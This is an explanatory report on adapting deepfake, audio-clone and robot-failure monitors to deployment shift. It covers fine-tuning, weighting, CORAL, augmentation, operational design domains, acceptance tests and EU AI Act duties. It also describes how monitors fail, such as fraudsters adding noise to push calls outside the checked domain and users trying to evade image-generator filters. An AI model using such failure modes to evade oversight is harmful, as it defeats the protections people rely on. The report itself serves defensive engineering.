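A silent clip contains no voice to judge, and its label presumably comes from the rest of the recording. Music is a more serious problem because it raised the share of missed fakes by 26.1%, and people who make fakes often add it. An operator could collect more labelled clips with music, but the training set already included such clips, so fixing the problem might take many more.

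### Why the image detectors barely improved

UFD learned to label every image fake, which gave it 63% accuracy because most of the images were fake. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images.

The number of images was not the main obstacle. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports 81% accuracy and an AUC of 0.89 on the test set after training on the same 1,161 images. Always answering "fake" would score 61%, and the best commercial detector scored 82%.

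Their approach resembles UFD, which puts a single trainable layer on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. But UFD leaves CLIP's weights fixed. Castaneda and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights worked better, because the features that identify objects are not the best ones for spotting fakes. They also tried several learning rates and ways of lowering the rate during training. With one network, accuracy on validation images was 64% at the highest learning rate and 85% at the lowest. These comparisons used only 116 images, so small differences between settings could be due to chance, but the 21-point gap is very unlikely to be.

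Networks without pretraining mostly stayed between 61% and 71%. About a thousand labelled images were enough to adapt a pretrained network, which already had useful features, but too few to train one from scratch. A developer who sees no improvement after one attempt at fine-tuning with default settings can't conclude that the data are inadequate. The choice of examples also matters, since retraining on DF26 helped with clips from one generator and did harm with clips from another.

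### Looking up labelled examples

Labelled examples can also help without any change to the detector's weights. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?*, gave a detector a library of labelled clips. The detector, XLS-R-2B, had been trained on about 74,000 hours of speech, none of it from Deepfake-Eval-2024. For each new clip, their system computes an embedding, finds the five clips in the library with the most similar embeddings, and assigns the new clip the majority label among those five.

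| System | EER, 4-second clips | EER, 50-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Detector unchanged | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| Detector with a library from the 2024 data | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| Detector fine-tuned on the 2024 data (29 hours) | 12.2% | 9.0% |

On short clips, the library gave about four-fifths as much improvement as fine-tuning. In another version, Wang and colleagues averaged the detector's own scores for the similar clips instead of using their labels, and the EER stayed at 27.2%. The improvement therefore came from the labels, and the detector's embeddings must already have separated many clips whose final scores were wrong.

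An operator can add a new kind of fake to the library as soon as someone has labelled a few examples, whereas fine-tuning requires another round of training and testing. But the library helps little when new recordings differ from those in it, so it needs the same upkeep as a training set.

Some domains stay difficult even with matched training data and a newer detector. *WaveSP-Net* (2025) reports an EER of 10.6% on four-second clips from the 2024 data. A closely related version of the detector, trained on matched data for each dataset, got about one clip in eight wrong there (an EER of 13.2%) but had an EER of only 0.19% on SpoofCeleb.

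### Counting old examples differently

Suppose an operator has no labels from deployment but plenty of unlabelled traffic. If the shift is a pure covariate shift, so that the old labels are still correct, importance weighting can repair it by counting each training item w(x) times, where

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

If err(x) is the probability that the monitor mislabels input x, the weighted error on the source data equals the ordinary error on the target data:

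Σ_x P_S(x) · w(x) · err(x) = Σ_x P_T(x) · err(x)

The next example has four training calls, three from handsets and one from a speakerphone. In deployment, half the calls come from speakerphones. Each handset call gets a weight of 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, and the speakerphone call gets 0.50/0.25, or 2.

| Invented example | Weight | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handset, genuine voice | 2/3 | Right | Right |
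| Handset, genuine voice | 2/3 | Right | Wrong |
| Handset, cloned voice | 2/3 | Right | Right |
| Speakerphone, cloned voice | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| Ordinary error | | 25% | 25% |
| Weighted error | | 50% | 17% |

Ordinary training doesn't favor either monitor, but weighted training favors B because B makes its mistake on the kind of call that will become less common.

The method requires overlap: every kind of input that occurs in deployment must also occur in the training data. If a fifth of deployment calls pass through a neural codec and no training call does, the formula divides by zero, and there is no training call to count more often. A small overlap causes trouble too. The weights leave a training set worth about

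(Σ w)² / Σ w²

equally weighted items. If only 100 of 10,000 training calls come from speakerphones, each of them gets a weight of 50, and the whole set is worth about 396 calls. A single wrong label among those 100 then counts as 50 wrong labels.

Nobody knows P_S(x) or P_T(x) for something as complicated as a phone call, but a domain classifier can estimate their ratio. If the training and deployment samples are the same size, and the classifier gives a training item a probability p of coming from deployment, the item's weight is p/(1 − p). An item with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. This method fails when the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, as it did in Leong's tests.

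Weighting may also barely affect what a large neural network learns, because a network that already labels every training item correctly has zero error under any set of weights. The method is better suited to thresholds, where it had partial success in *Available Guardrails*, and to small classifiers such as linear probes.

### Making the domains look alike

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and Lempitsky published in 2015, changes the monitor's features instead of the weights of its examples. It trains three networks together. The first, the extractor, turns each input into a vector of features. The second predicts the label from that vector and learns from labelled source items. The third tries to tell from the vector whether the input came from the source or from deployment. The training adjusts the extractor to minimise

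(label error) − β · (domain error)

where β sets the balance between the two aims. The minus sign rewards the extractor for features that confuse the domain classifier. If training succeeds, the features no longer reveal where an input came from, and the hope is that a label classifier trained on source features will work on deployment features as well.

This amounts to reducing the divergence term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but it can increase the other term, λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach. The objective allows the extractor to give genuine deployment calls the same features as cloned source calls. Without labels from deployment, this error can't be measured during training.

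A change in the base rate makes some such errors unavoidable. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the monitor must flag the same share of inputs in both. Let the share of harmful items be π_S in the source and π_T in deployment. Then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ | π_S − π_T |

because the monitor's alarm rate can't be equal to two different base rates at once. If half the training calls are clones but only one deployment call in 1,000 is, the two error rates must add up to at least 49.9%. A monitor that is perfect on the training data would flag half of all customers' calls. The developer can avoid this by resampling the training data to match the deployment base rate, but has to know that rate first.

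Measured results are mixed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data from Unknown Sources via Dual-Path Guidance* (2025) uses unlabelled faces to adapt a detector of altered faces. Adding a loss that aligns features across domains raised AUC by 6.6%, to 0.933. The loss is one part of a larger system that also assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled faces. Fomin's adversarial penalty did little for probes that detect malicious prompts.

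### Matching averages and correlations

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, is a simpler way to align two domains. It matches only the covariances of the features, which describe how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. If there is a single feature, with a standard deviation of 2 in the training data and 3 in deployment, CORAL multiplies the training values by 1.5. The developer then trains the classifier on the rescaled data with the original labels.

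With many features, the multiplier becomes a matrix A. If Σ_s and Σ_t are the source and target covariances, and L_s and L_t are their matrix square roots in the sense that L_s·L_sᵀ = Σ_s and L_t·L_tᵀ = Σ_t, then

A = L_t · L_s⁻¹

gives the transformed source features a covariance of A·Σ_s·Aᵀ = Σ_t.

Thani, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, tested CORAL as the last of several steps before classification. They trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on Fake-or-Real, without using any Fake-or-Real labels in training. A pretrained speech model turned each recording into 1,024 numbers. A power transformation made the distribution of each number closer to a bell curve. Feature selection then kept the 512 numbers that best separated real from fake speech in ASVspoof. Principal component analysis reduced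 these to the 256 directions along which recordings from both datasets varied most. After CORAL, a simple linear classifier labelled each recording as real or fake.

| Steps so far | Does the new step use deployment recordings? | Accuracy | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model and classifier only | No | 52.0% | 0.564 | 48.1% |
| Power transformation | No | 54.5% | 0.591 | 45.6% |
| Feature selection | No | 58.0% | 0.623 | 42.1% |
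| Principal component analysis | Yes | 59.5% | 0.638 | 40.6% |
| CORAL | Yes | 62.7% | 0.696 | 37.4% |

The complete method raised accuracy by 10.7 points, and the gain held across ten random splits of the data. But the two steps that use recordings from the new domain contributed only 4.7 of those points. The rest came from cleaner features and better feature selection, which require no deployment data. Accuracy was also far below the 96.2% that the same method reached when it trained on Fake-or-Real itself. In the opposite direction, from Fake-or-Real to ASVspoof, accuracy was 63.6%.

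Two details may have worsened CORAL's results. Thani and colleagues print the factors of A in the opposite order, which in general doesn't produce the target covariance. If their software did the same, they measured something other than CORAL. The base rates also differ, since fakes outnumber genuine recordings nine to one in their ASVspoof data, while Fake-or-Real is evenly split. When a feature's average differs between real and fake speech, that difference adds to the feature's variance in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the share of fakes. This factor is 0.09 for ASVspoof and 0.25 for Fake-or-Real. CORAL would therefore stretch that feature even if real speech sounded the same in both datasets and fake speech did too.

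The strongest argument for the method is that it needs little compute. Excluding the speech model, all the steps together took about 1.1 seconds for 10,000 recordings on an ordinary processor. But the detector is only 63% accurate, so it is still of little use on its own.

### Simulating deployment conditions

A developer who knows how deployment will alter the inputs can alter the training data in the same way, which is called augmentation. To prepare a detector for phone calls, for example, the developer adds echo and noise to clean recordings, passes them through phone codecs, and keeps the original labels. Augmentation needs no data from deployment, but the simulated conditions must resemble the real ones, and the alterations must not change the correct labels.

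The first assumption is more likely to fail. For example, training with H.264 compression improved Aliyev and Rustamov's video detector, but training with equally strong JPEG compression hardly helped. Augmentation can also require substantial resources, as it did with long prompts for the Gemini probe, and it can remove a clue that is valid in some settings, as it did when Abdullah and colleagues added compressed speech.

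When nobody knows what future inputs will sound like, a developer can vary the features instead of the recordings. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech*, did this for fakes from codec-based synthesizers. Their training fakes were the usual substitutes, real speech that had passed through one of 31 neural codecs. For each recording, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every internal feature over time. They then measure how much these two numbers vary among the recordings in a training batch, written S_μ and S_σ. Random numbers ε₁ and ε₂ produce a new mean and a new standard deviation, and the feature x becomes

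x′ = (σ + ε₂·S_σ) · (x − μ)/σ + (μ + ε₁·S_μ)

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, with S_μ = 0.5 and S_σ = 0.2. If ε₁ is 1 and ε₂ is −1, the new mean is 2.5 and the new standard deviation is 0.8, so a value of 3 becomes 3.3. The pattern over time stays the same, but its level and scale change, much as they might with another codec or microphone.

The researchers tested the method on speech from 17 codec-based synthesizers, then on a harder set from 40 others.

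| Detector | EER, 17 synthesizers | EER, 40 synthesizers |
|---|---|---|
| Older pretrained model, trained on the substitute fakes | 11.9% | 27.1% |
| Model pretrained on many kinds of fake speech, no further training | 4.0% | 22.2% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on the substitute fakes | 3.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with feature augmentation | 3.0% | 21.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the better pretrained model. Augmentation lowered the EER by 0.56 points on the first set and 0.39 on the second. The first set has 850 genuine and 931 fake recordings, so chance could easily explain a difference of 0.56 points, which is about five recordings of each kind. The measured mismatch also changed little. The overlap between training and test features rose only from 42.9% to 43.0% for the means, and from 65.0% to 67.1% for the standard deviations.

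The method can only vary features in ways that the training batch already varies. Each batch held 14 four-second clips, all with speech from one collection, whereas some recordings in the harder set last more than two minutes. Chen and colleagues suspect that length is partly why that set is so difficult, and random variation in four-second clips would not imitate recordings that long.

### A robot monitor trained in simulation

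For a robot, an operator can simulate the whole domain. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, worked with models that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Their monitor is a probe that reads the model's activations at every moment t and computes a risk r_t that the task will fail. It raises an alarm when

r_t > μ_t + q_α

Here μ_t is the typical risk at that moment in successful runs, and q_α is a margin based on a separate set of calibration runs. A higher α means a smaller margin and more alarms.

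An earlier version of the monitor, SAFE, used only ordinary runs. SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects on the table, a different background or a reworded instruction. The researchers repeated each task under the new conditions because the robot may move differently and may fail where it had succeeded. These extra runs can go into the probe's training data, the calibration data or both. The table gives F1 on a physical robot arm with two control models, averaged over nine values of α.

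| Monitor | F1, π0 | F1, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only (SAFE) | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Altered runs in training | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Altered runs in calibration | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Altered runs in both (SAFECAST) | 0.541 | 0.805 |
| An alarm on every run | 0.732 | 0.765 |

Altered runs raised F1 more in the training data than in the calibration data. Calibration only sets the threshold, and a new threshold can't correct a probe that gives the wrong runs high scores. With π0, however, every version did worse than a monitor that flags every run. About 58% of the π0 runs failed, so flagging every run is often right, and SAFECAST's F1 stayed below that monitor's 0.732 at every α tested. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST did beat flagging every run.

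In another experiment, the researchers trained the π0 probe entirely in simulation and used altered physical runs only to set the threshold. Its F1 was 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a probe trained and calibrated on physical runs. The 0.478 matches SAFECAST's average over all 15 values of α, which would explain why it is lower than the 0.541 in the table. The area under the curve rose from 0.228 to 0.410. That area covers only the false positive rates that the tested thresholds reached, so 0.5 is not the chance level here.

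Training on simulated runs probably works better because there are more of them. The simulator supplied 539 labelled training runs for π0, compared with 76 from the physical robot. Simulated runs are less realistic, but a probe can learn much more from seven times as many. A team that can collect only a few physical runs may do best to use them for calibration and testing.

When Rajaprakash and colleagues altered the runs in more ways, by also changing the lighting and tabletop texture and adding other rewordings, the monitor generally did worse than with distracting objects and simple paraphrases alone. They also warn that the usual conformal guarantee no longer holds, since the altered runs only approximate what the robot will meet.

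### Choosing a method

The measured gains below come from different monitors and tests, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Labels from deployment | Main cost | Measured gain | What it can't handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 1,000 images or 29 hours of audio | Labelling | AASIST's AUC from 0.43 to 0.91 | Fakes unlike the labelled ones |
| Library of labelled examples | As for fine-tuning | Labelling, plus a search for each input | EER from 27.2% to 15.1% | Inputs unlike those in the library |
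| Importance weighting | None | A domain classifier | A gate's precision from 75.3% to 86.7%, with a target of 90% | New kinds of input |
| Domain-adversarial training | None | Full retraining | Little for Fomin's probes | An unknown change in the base rate |
| CORAL | None | Seconds of computing | 3.2 points of accuracy | Differences other than covariance |
| Augmentation of inputs | None | Longer training | 9.75 points of AUC on heavily compressed video | Conditions that nobody simulated |
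| Augmentation of features | None | Slightly longer training | EER from 3.6% to 3.0% | Variation absent from the training data |
| Simulated training, physical calibration | A few dozen runs | A simulator | F1 from 0.478 to 0.523 | Behaviour that the simulator gets wrong |

Methods that used labels repaired the most when the mismatch was large and its cause was unclear. Fine-tuning recovered 84% of the AUC that AASIST had lost, whereas the complete method of Thani and colleagues recovered about 24% of the accuracy gap between ASVspoof and Fake-or-Real. The two steps of that method that used deployment recordings recovered 11% of the gap. Unlike the other methods without labels, augmenting the inputs can often prevent most of the loss if the developer knows exactly which codec or resolution the monitor's inputs will have.

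Methods that use no new labels cannot repair a concept shift, because they rely on the old labels. Someone has to relabel at least the affected items.

An operator also needs some labels to check whether an unsupervised method has worked, since the same alignment can help or do harm. With 200 labelled recordings, an accuracy of about 60% has a 95% margin of error of roughly seven points either way. That is precise enough to detect a gain like the full audio method's 10.7 points, but detecting CORAL's 3.2-point gain would require a thousand recordings or more. A developer with that many labelled recordings could use most of them for fine-tuning instead.

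## How can a monitor be kept within the domain it was trained for?

Retraining takes labels and time, so operators also need a way to keep a monitor away from inputs it can't handle. Engineers of self-driving vehicles do this with an operational design domain (ODD), a written list of the conditions a system is meant to work in, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee may no longer hold once the system leaves its ODD.

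The operational design domain (ODD) can include inputs that the training data barely covers. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Its ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the detector may never have learned because few training images showed them. Tests can reveal some of these gaps, but not all. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible to validate a complete ODD when the inputs are as varied as camera images.

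### An ODD for a cloned-voice detector

This table is a draft for an invented phone company. Its detector may flag at most 1% of genuine calls and miss at most 10% of clones, with the same threshold for every call.

| Condition | Stated domain | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Korean and English | Both error limits, separately for each language, with a range of accents |
| Codec | Five phone codecs at listed bitrates, no neural codecs | Both limits for each codec, with calls sent over the company's own network |
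| Clip length | At least five seconds of speech | Both limits on clips with exactly five seconds of speech, cut at random points |
| Noise | Speech at least 10 decibels above the background | Both limits at 10 decibels, with street, car and café noise in genuine and cloned calls alike |
| Generators | Twelve named cloning tools, with version numbers | The miss limit for each tool, plus the measured miss rate for two tools left out of training |
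| Share of clones | Between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200 calls | At least one correct alarm in 25, calculated for 1 in 2,000 |

Most of the tests are at the edge of the domain, because an average over all noise levels could hide a failure at the worst one. Long calls need a separate test, because a detector trained on short clips may do badly on them. The random cuts and the noise in both classes keep a detector from passing by relying on silence.

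The last test is a calculation. If 50 of 100,000 calls are clones, a detector that just meets both error limits raises 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 23 is correct. If the share of clones rises above 1 in 200, the company should reconsider the threshold, because catching more clones may then be worth more false alarms.

The company also has to decide how many calls to test. Suppose it uses 2,000 genuine calls and 200 clones for each condition, and allows 12 errors on each group. A detector with error rates exactly at the limits would pass the genuine-call test about 4% of the time and the clone test about 3% of the time. But a detector with half the permitted error rates would pass both only 63% of the time. Across ten such conditions with independent results, this better detector would pass all ten only 1% of the time. With four times as many calls, and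 the allowed errors set for the same level of confidence, its chance of passing all ten would rise to over 99%. The calls must also be varied, since 800 clones of the same ten voices provide much less evidence than 800 clones of different voices.

Hodge and colleagues say independent testers must do this kind of verification before deployment. The results go into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. It must be approved before deployment and kept up to date afterwards.

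### Testing conditions in combination

A detector might pass the codec test and the noise test but fail on a noisy call with a poor codec. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test combinations of conditions, with a road-sign classifier as the example. The method builds on AMLAS, a University of York process for collecting evidence that a machine-learning component is safe.

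They start by listing effects that could cause errors, such as haze and blur, and write each one as a formula. For haze of colour C and strength ε, between 0 and 1, each pixel x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

Two effects at five strengths each give 25 combinations, so the researchers make 25 altered copies of the test set. They measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and assign it a safety level. Accuracy above 90% might mean normal operation, for example, and accuracy below 20% an emergency stop. They then train a second classifier to predict the safety level from an image. It runs in the vehicle alongside the first and doesn't have to identify whether rain or fog caused the blur.

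The phone company could do the same with five codecs and five noise levels. This might show that the detector tolerates more noise with a good codec than with a poor one, which a single limit of 10 decibels does not account for. However, the method depends on how closely the simulated conditions match real ones, so the company should still base its acceptance tests on real calls.

### Refusing a call or passing it to a person

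Input checks can enforce only part of the ODD. During a call, software can measure the noise level and the length of the speech, and estimate the language. The company knows which codecs its own network uses, but not always those used by other networks. Input checks cannot identify the cloning tool, and the share of clones can only be measured across many calls.

If a call fails a check, the monitor can give no verdict or send the call to a human reviewer. Suppose that 95,000 of the company's 100,000 daily calls are in Korean or English, and that 2% of them fail a check. The other 5,000 are in languages outside the ODD, and the software recognises and refuses 90% of them. Only 6.4% of all calls are refused, but the rate is so high for other languages that customers who speak Vietnamese or Chinese have almost no protection. The language software will probably also refuse some Korean speakers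 with strong accents. Human reviewers can't cover most of the 6,400 refused calls, because staff who can check 200 calls a day would reach only 3% of them, and they would need to know the languages.

Fraudsters can also get around the monitor by adding noise until a call falls outside the ODD and the monitor refuses to check it. The phone should therefore tell the customer when it could not check a call. If this message appears too often, though, customers will learn to ignore it.

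A monitor may cope with some unfamiliar inputs, so refusing them isn't always the safer choice. The text monitor in *AudioGuard*, for example, partly coped with languages missing from its safety training. Before excluding a language permanently, the company should measure the detector's errors on a labelled sample of calls in that language. It should also report refusal rates for each language and customer group.

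### Sending inputs to a specialised monitor

An operator with several monitors can send each input to the one that suits it best. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes BitMind Forensics, a commercial detector with separate models for images, general video and videos of people. On face-swap videos from DFDC, the model for videos of people had an AUC of 0.947, and the image model applied frame by frame had an AUC of 0.762. The two tests didn't use the same set of clips, but the difference is large.

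Choosing a model by input quality was less successful. The image detector averages the outputs of four networks, some of which perform better on compressed or shrunken images. Miyachi and Uys tried using different networks for different levels of quality. AUC improved at every level, but scores from different levels were no longer comparable, so the method didn't help when a single threshold was used for all levels. An operator using this method would need a separate threshold and acceptance test for each level.

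### Converting inputs to a standard format

Software can give every recording the same sampling rate, loudness and number of channels, both in training and in use. This takes little effort and removes accidental differences, but it can't restore lost detail. BitMind's image detector resizes every image to 384 × 384 pixels, yet its AUC on face swaps fell from 0.936 to 0.799 when the images had first been shrunk to 128 pixels.

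A more drastic option is to reduce every input to the quality of the worst. The phone company could remove everything above 4 kHz from all calls, so that calls from old and new networks would be more alike. How much this harms detection depends on the format. In the tests by Sukhdeve and colleagues, G.711 harmed AASIST's performance much less than GSM did, but AASIST was already doing badly without any codec, so a better detector might get worse by more.

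### Retesting after a change

Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy, which sets out in advance what to do when a problem appears. It covers the immediate response, how to judge the effect of the problem, and how to fix it. If another network introduces a new codec, for example, the phone company could give no verdict on calls that use it until the detector has passed the codec test. Different changes call for different tests:

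| Change | What to repeat | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the monitor, or of a model whose activations it reads | Choice of threshold, then all tests | Computing, if the recordings are on file |
| New codec or noise-suppression software | Codec and noise tests | New recordings from the network |
| New cloning tool | Miss test for that tool | Several hundred new clones |
| New policy on what counts as harmful | All tests, after relabelling the affected items | Reviewers' time |

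The test recordings also go out of date, and developers who use the same ones repeatedly may end up tuning the detector to them. Developers can supplement the recordings by running the new version silently beside the old one for a week and labelling a sample of the calls on which the two disagree. This takes less labelling than checking random calls, but it can't reveal errors that both versions make.

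### A detector with regular updates

The company BitMind updates BitMind Forensics through a competition on Bittensor, a network that rewards participants in cryptocurrency. Some participants generate fakes and earn more if their fakes fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and whoever submits the best one in each round gets the whole reward. BitMind then trains the winning design further and releases it as a fixed, dated version.

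Miyachi and Uys, both of BitMind, tested successive versions on media from recent generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The table gives each version's AUC.

| Version | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The November version had not trained on any of the generators in the test. The later versions had trained on other fakes from the same families of generators, so these gains don't show how well those versions would handle unknown generators. The detector's design may also have changed between versions. The researchers didn't retrain one design with and without recent data, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from newer data.

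They also tested the April version on new fakes that competitors had made between late June and 8 July 2026. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 92.3% of 16,068 images and 80.0% of 17,039 videos. This is good evidence that the detector was still useful after more than two months, but the set contained no genuine media, so the test could not measure false positives. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 13.8% of the genuine videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and caught 58.2% of the fake ones. With thresholds that flagged only 1% of genuine items, it caught 58% of the fake images in that collection and 24% of the fake videos.

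Performance also depended on whose faces the images showed. On fakes made with the face-swapping tool Inswapper, AUC was 0.989 for CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, but 0.771 for FairFace, which was designed to balance racial groups. Miyachi and Uys suggest that FairFace's low resolution and the lack of a face-cropping step partly explain the gap. They give no results by racial group, so an operator would have to check for differences between groups.

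The researchers did not test BitMind's audio model or the live system, and they warn that their results don't estimate accuracy in deployment. They also cite an outside audit that found low detection rates in practice. The competition refreshes its test media about every four hours, but the versions in the table are two to three months apart. A customer's detector is only as recent as the latest release, and each release needs its own acceptance tests.

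### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets three requirements for "high-risk" AI systems that bear directly on a mismatch between training data and deployment. One is Article 10, which requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Where the purpose requires it, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The official summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "as far as possible", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

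Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor its performance after release. Neither article sets a maximum error rate. An operational design domain (ODD) with acceptance tests would be a natural way to show compliance, but the Act doesn't require one.

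The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 72 has no new date of its own, but since it covers only high-risk systems, in practice it takes effect on the same dates. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

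Most detailed technical standards are still missing. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one such standard for AI systems as published, and it covers quality management.

The amended Act also gives some companies a reason not to update their monitors. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its provider doesn't have to comply until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 regardless. Whether retraining on new fakes is a significant change will probably depend on the case. For new systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 lets the provider include planned changes in the original assessment,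 so that those changes don't require another one.

Another amendment could help companies check whether refusals fall mainly on certain groups. This check may require sensitive data, such as customers' ethnic origin or whether they have a speech disorder. Article 4a allows companies to process these data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data aren't enough. They must delete the data afterwards. This permission also covers systems that are not high-risk, but it doesn't oblige their operators to look for bias.

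### When the law covers the monitor itself

Whether the high-risk rules cover a monitor depends on its purpose and on the product that contains it:

| Monitor | Position under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| Phone app that warns customers about cloned voices | Probably not high-risk |
| Detector that helps police judge whether a recording is reliable evidence | Normally high-risk, from 2 December 2027 |
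| Monitor that stops a surgical robot | High-risk as a safety component, from 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor that stops an industrial robot | Similar requirements under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor in a car or an aircraft | Articles 10, 15 and 72 don't apply directly |
| Filter on an image generator | The generator's provider is responsible, from 2 December 2026 |

The new definition of a safety component covers the surgical robot's monitor as well as the system it watches, because it includes any component of a product or AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The phone app is probably not covered by the rules, because a product counts only if it needs outside certification for health or safety reasons. Certification for radio interference alone is not enough.

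Regulators must take the Act's requirements on data and accuracy into account when they write aviation rules, and similar provisions apply to cars. Methods such as AMLAS are useful because engineers can apply them both to the component that reads road signs and to the monitor that checks it. But AMLAS is guidance, and a company that follows it doesn't automatically comply with the law.

The law regulates the image generator, but the generator's compliance can depend on its monitor. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that can foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union names prompt filters and content classifiers as possible safeguards. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently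 unlikely, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. A provider would struggle to show this if its filter works well on a public benchmark but misses the harmful prompts its own users write.
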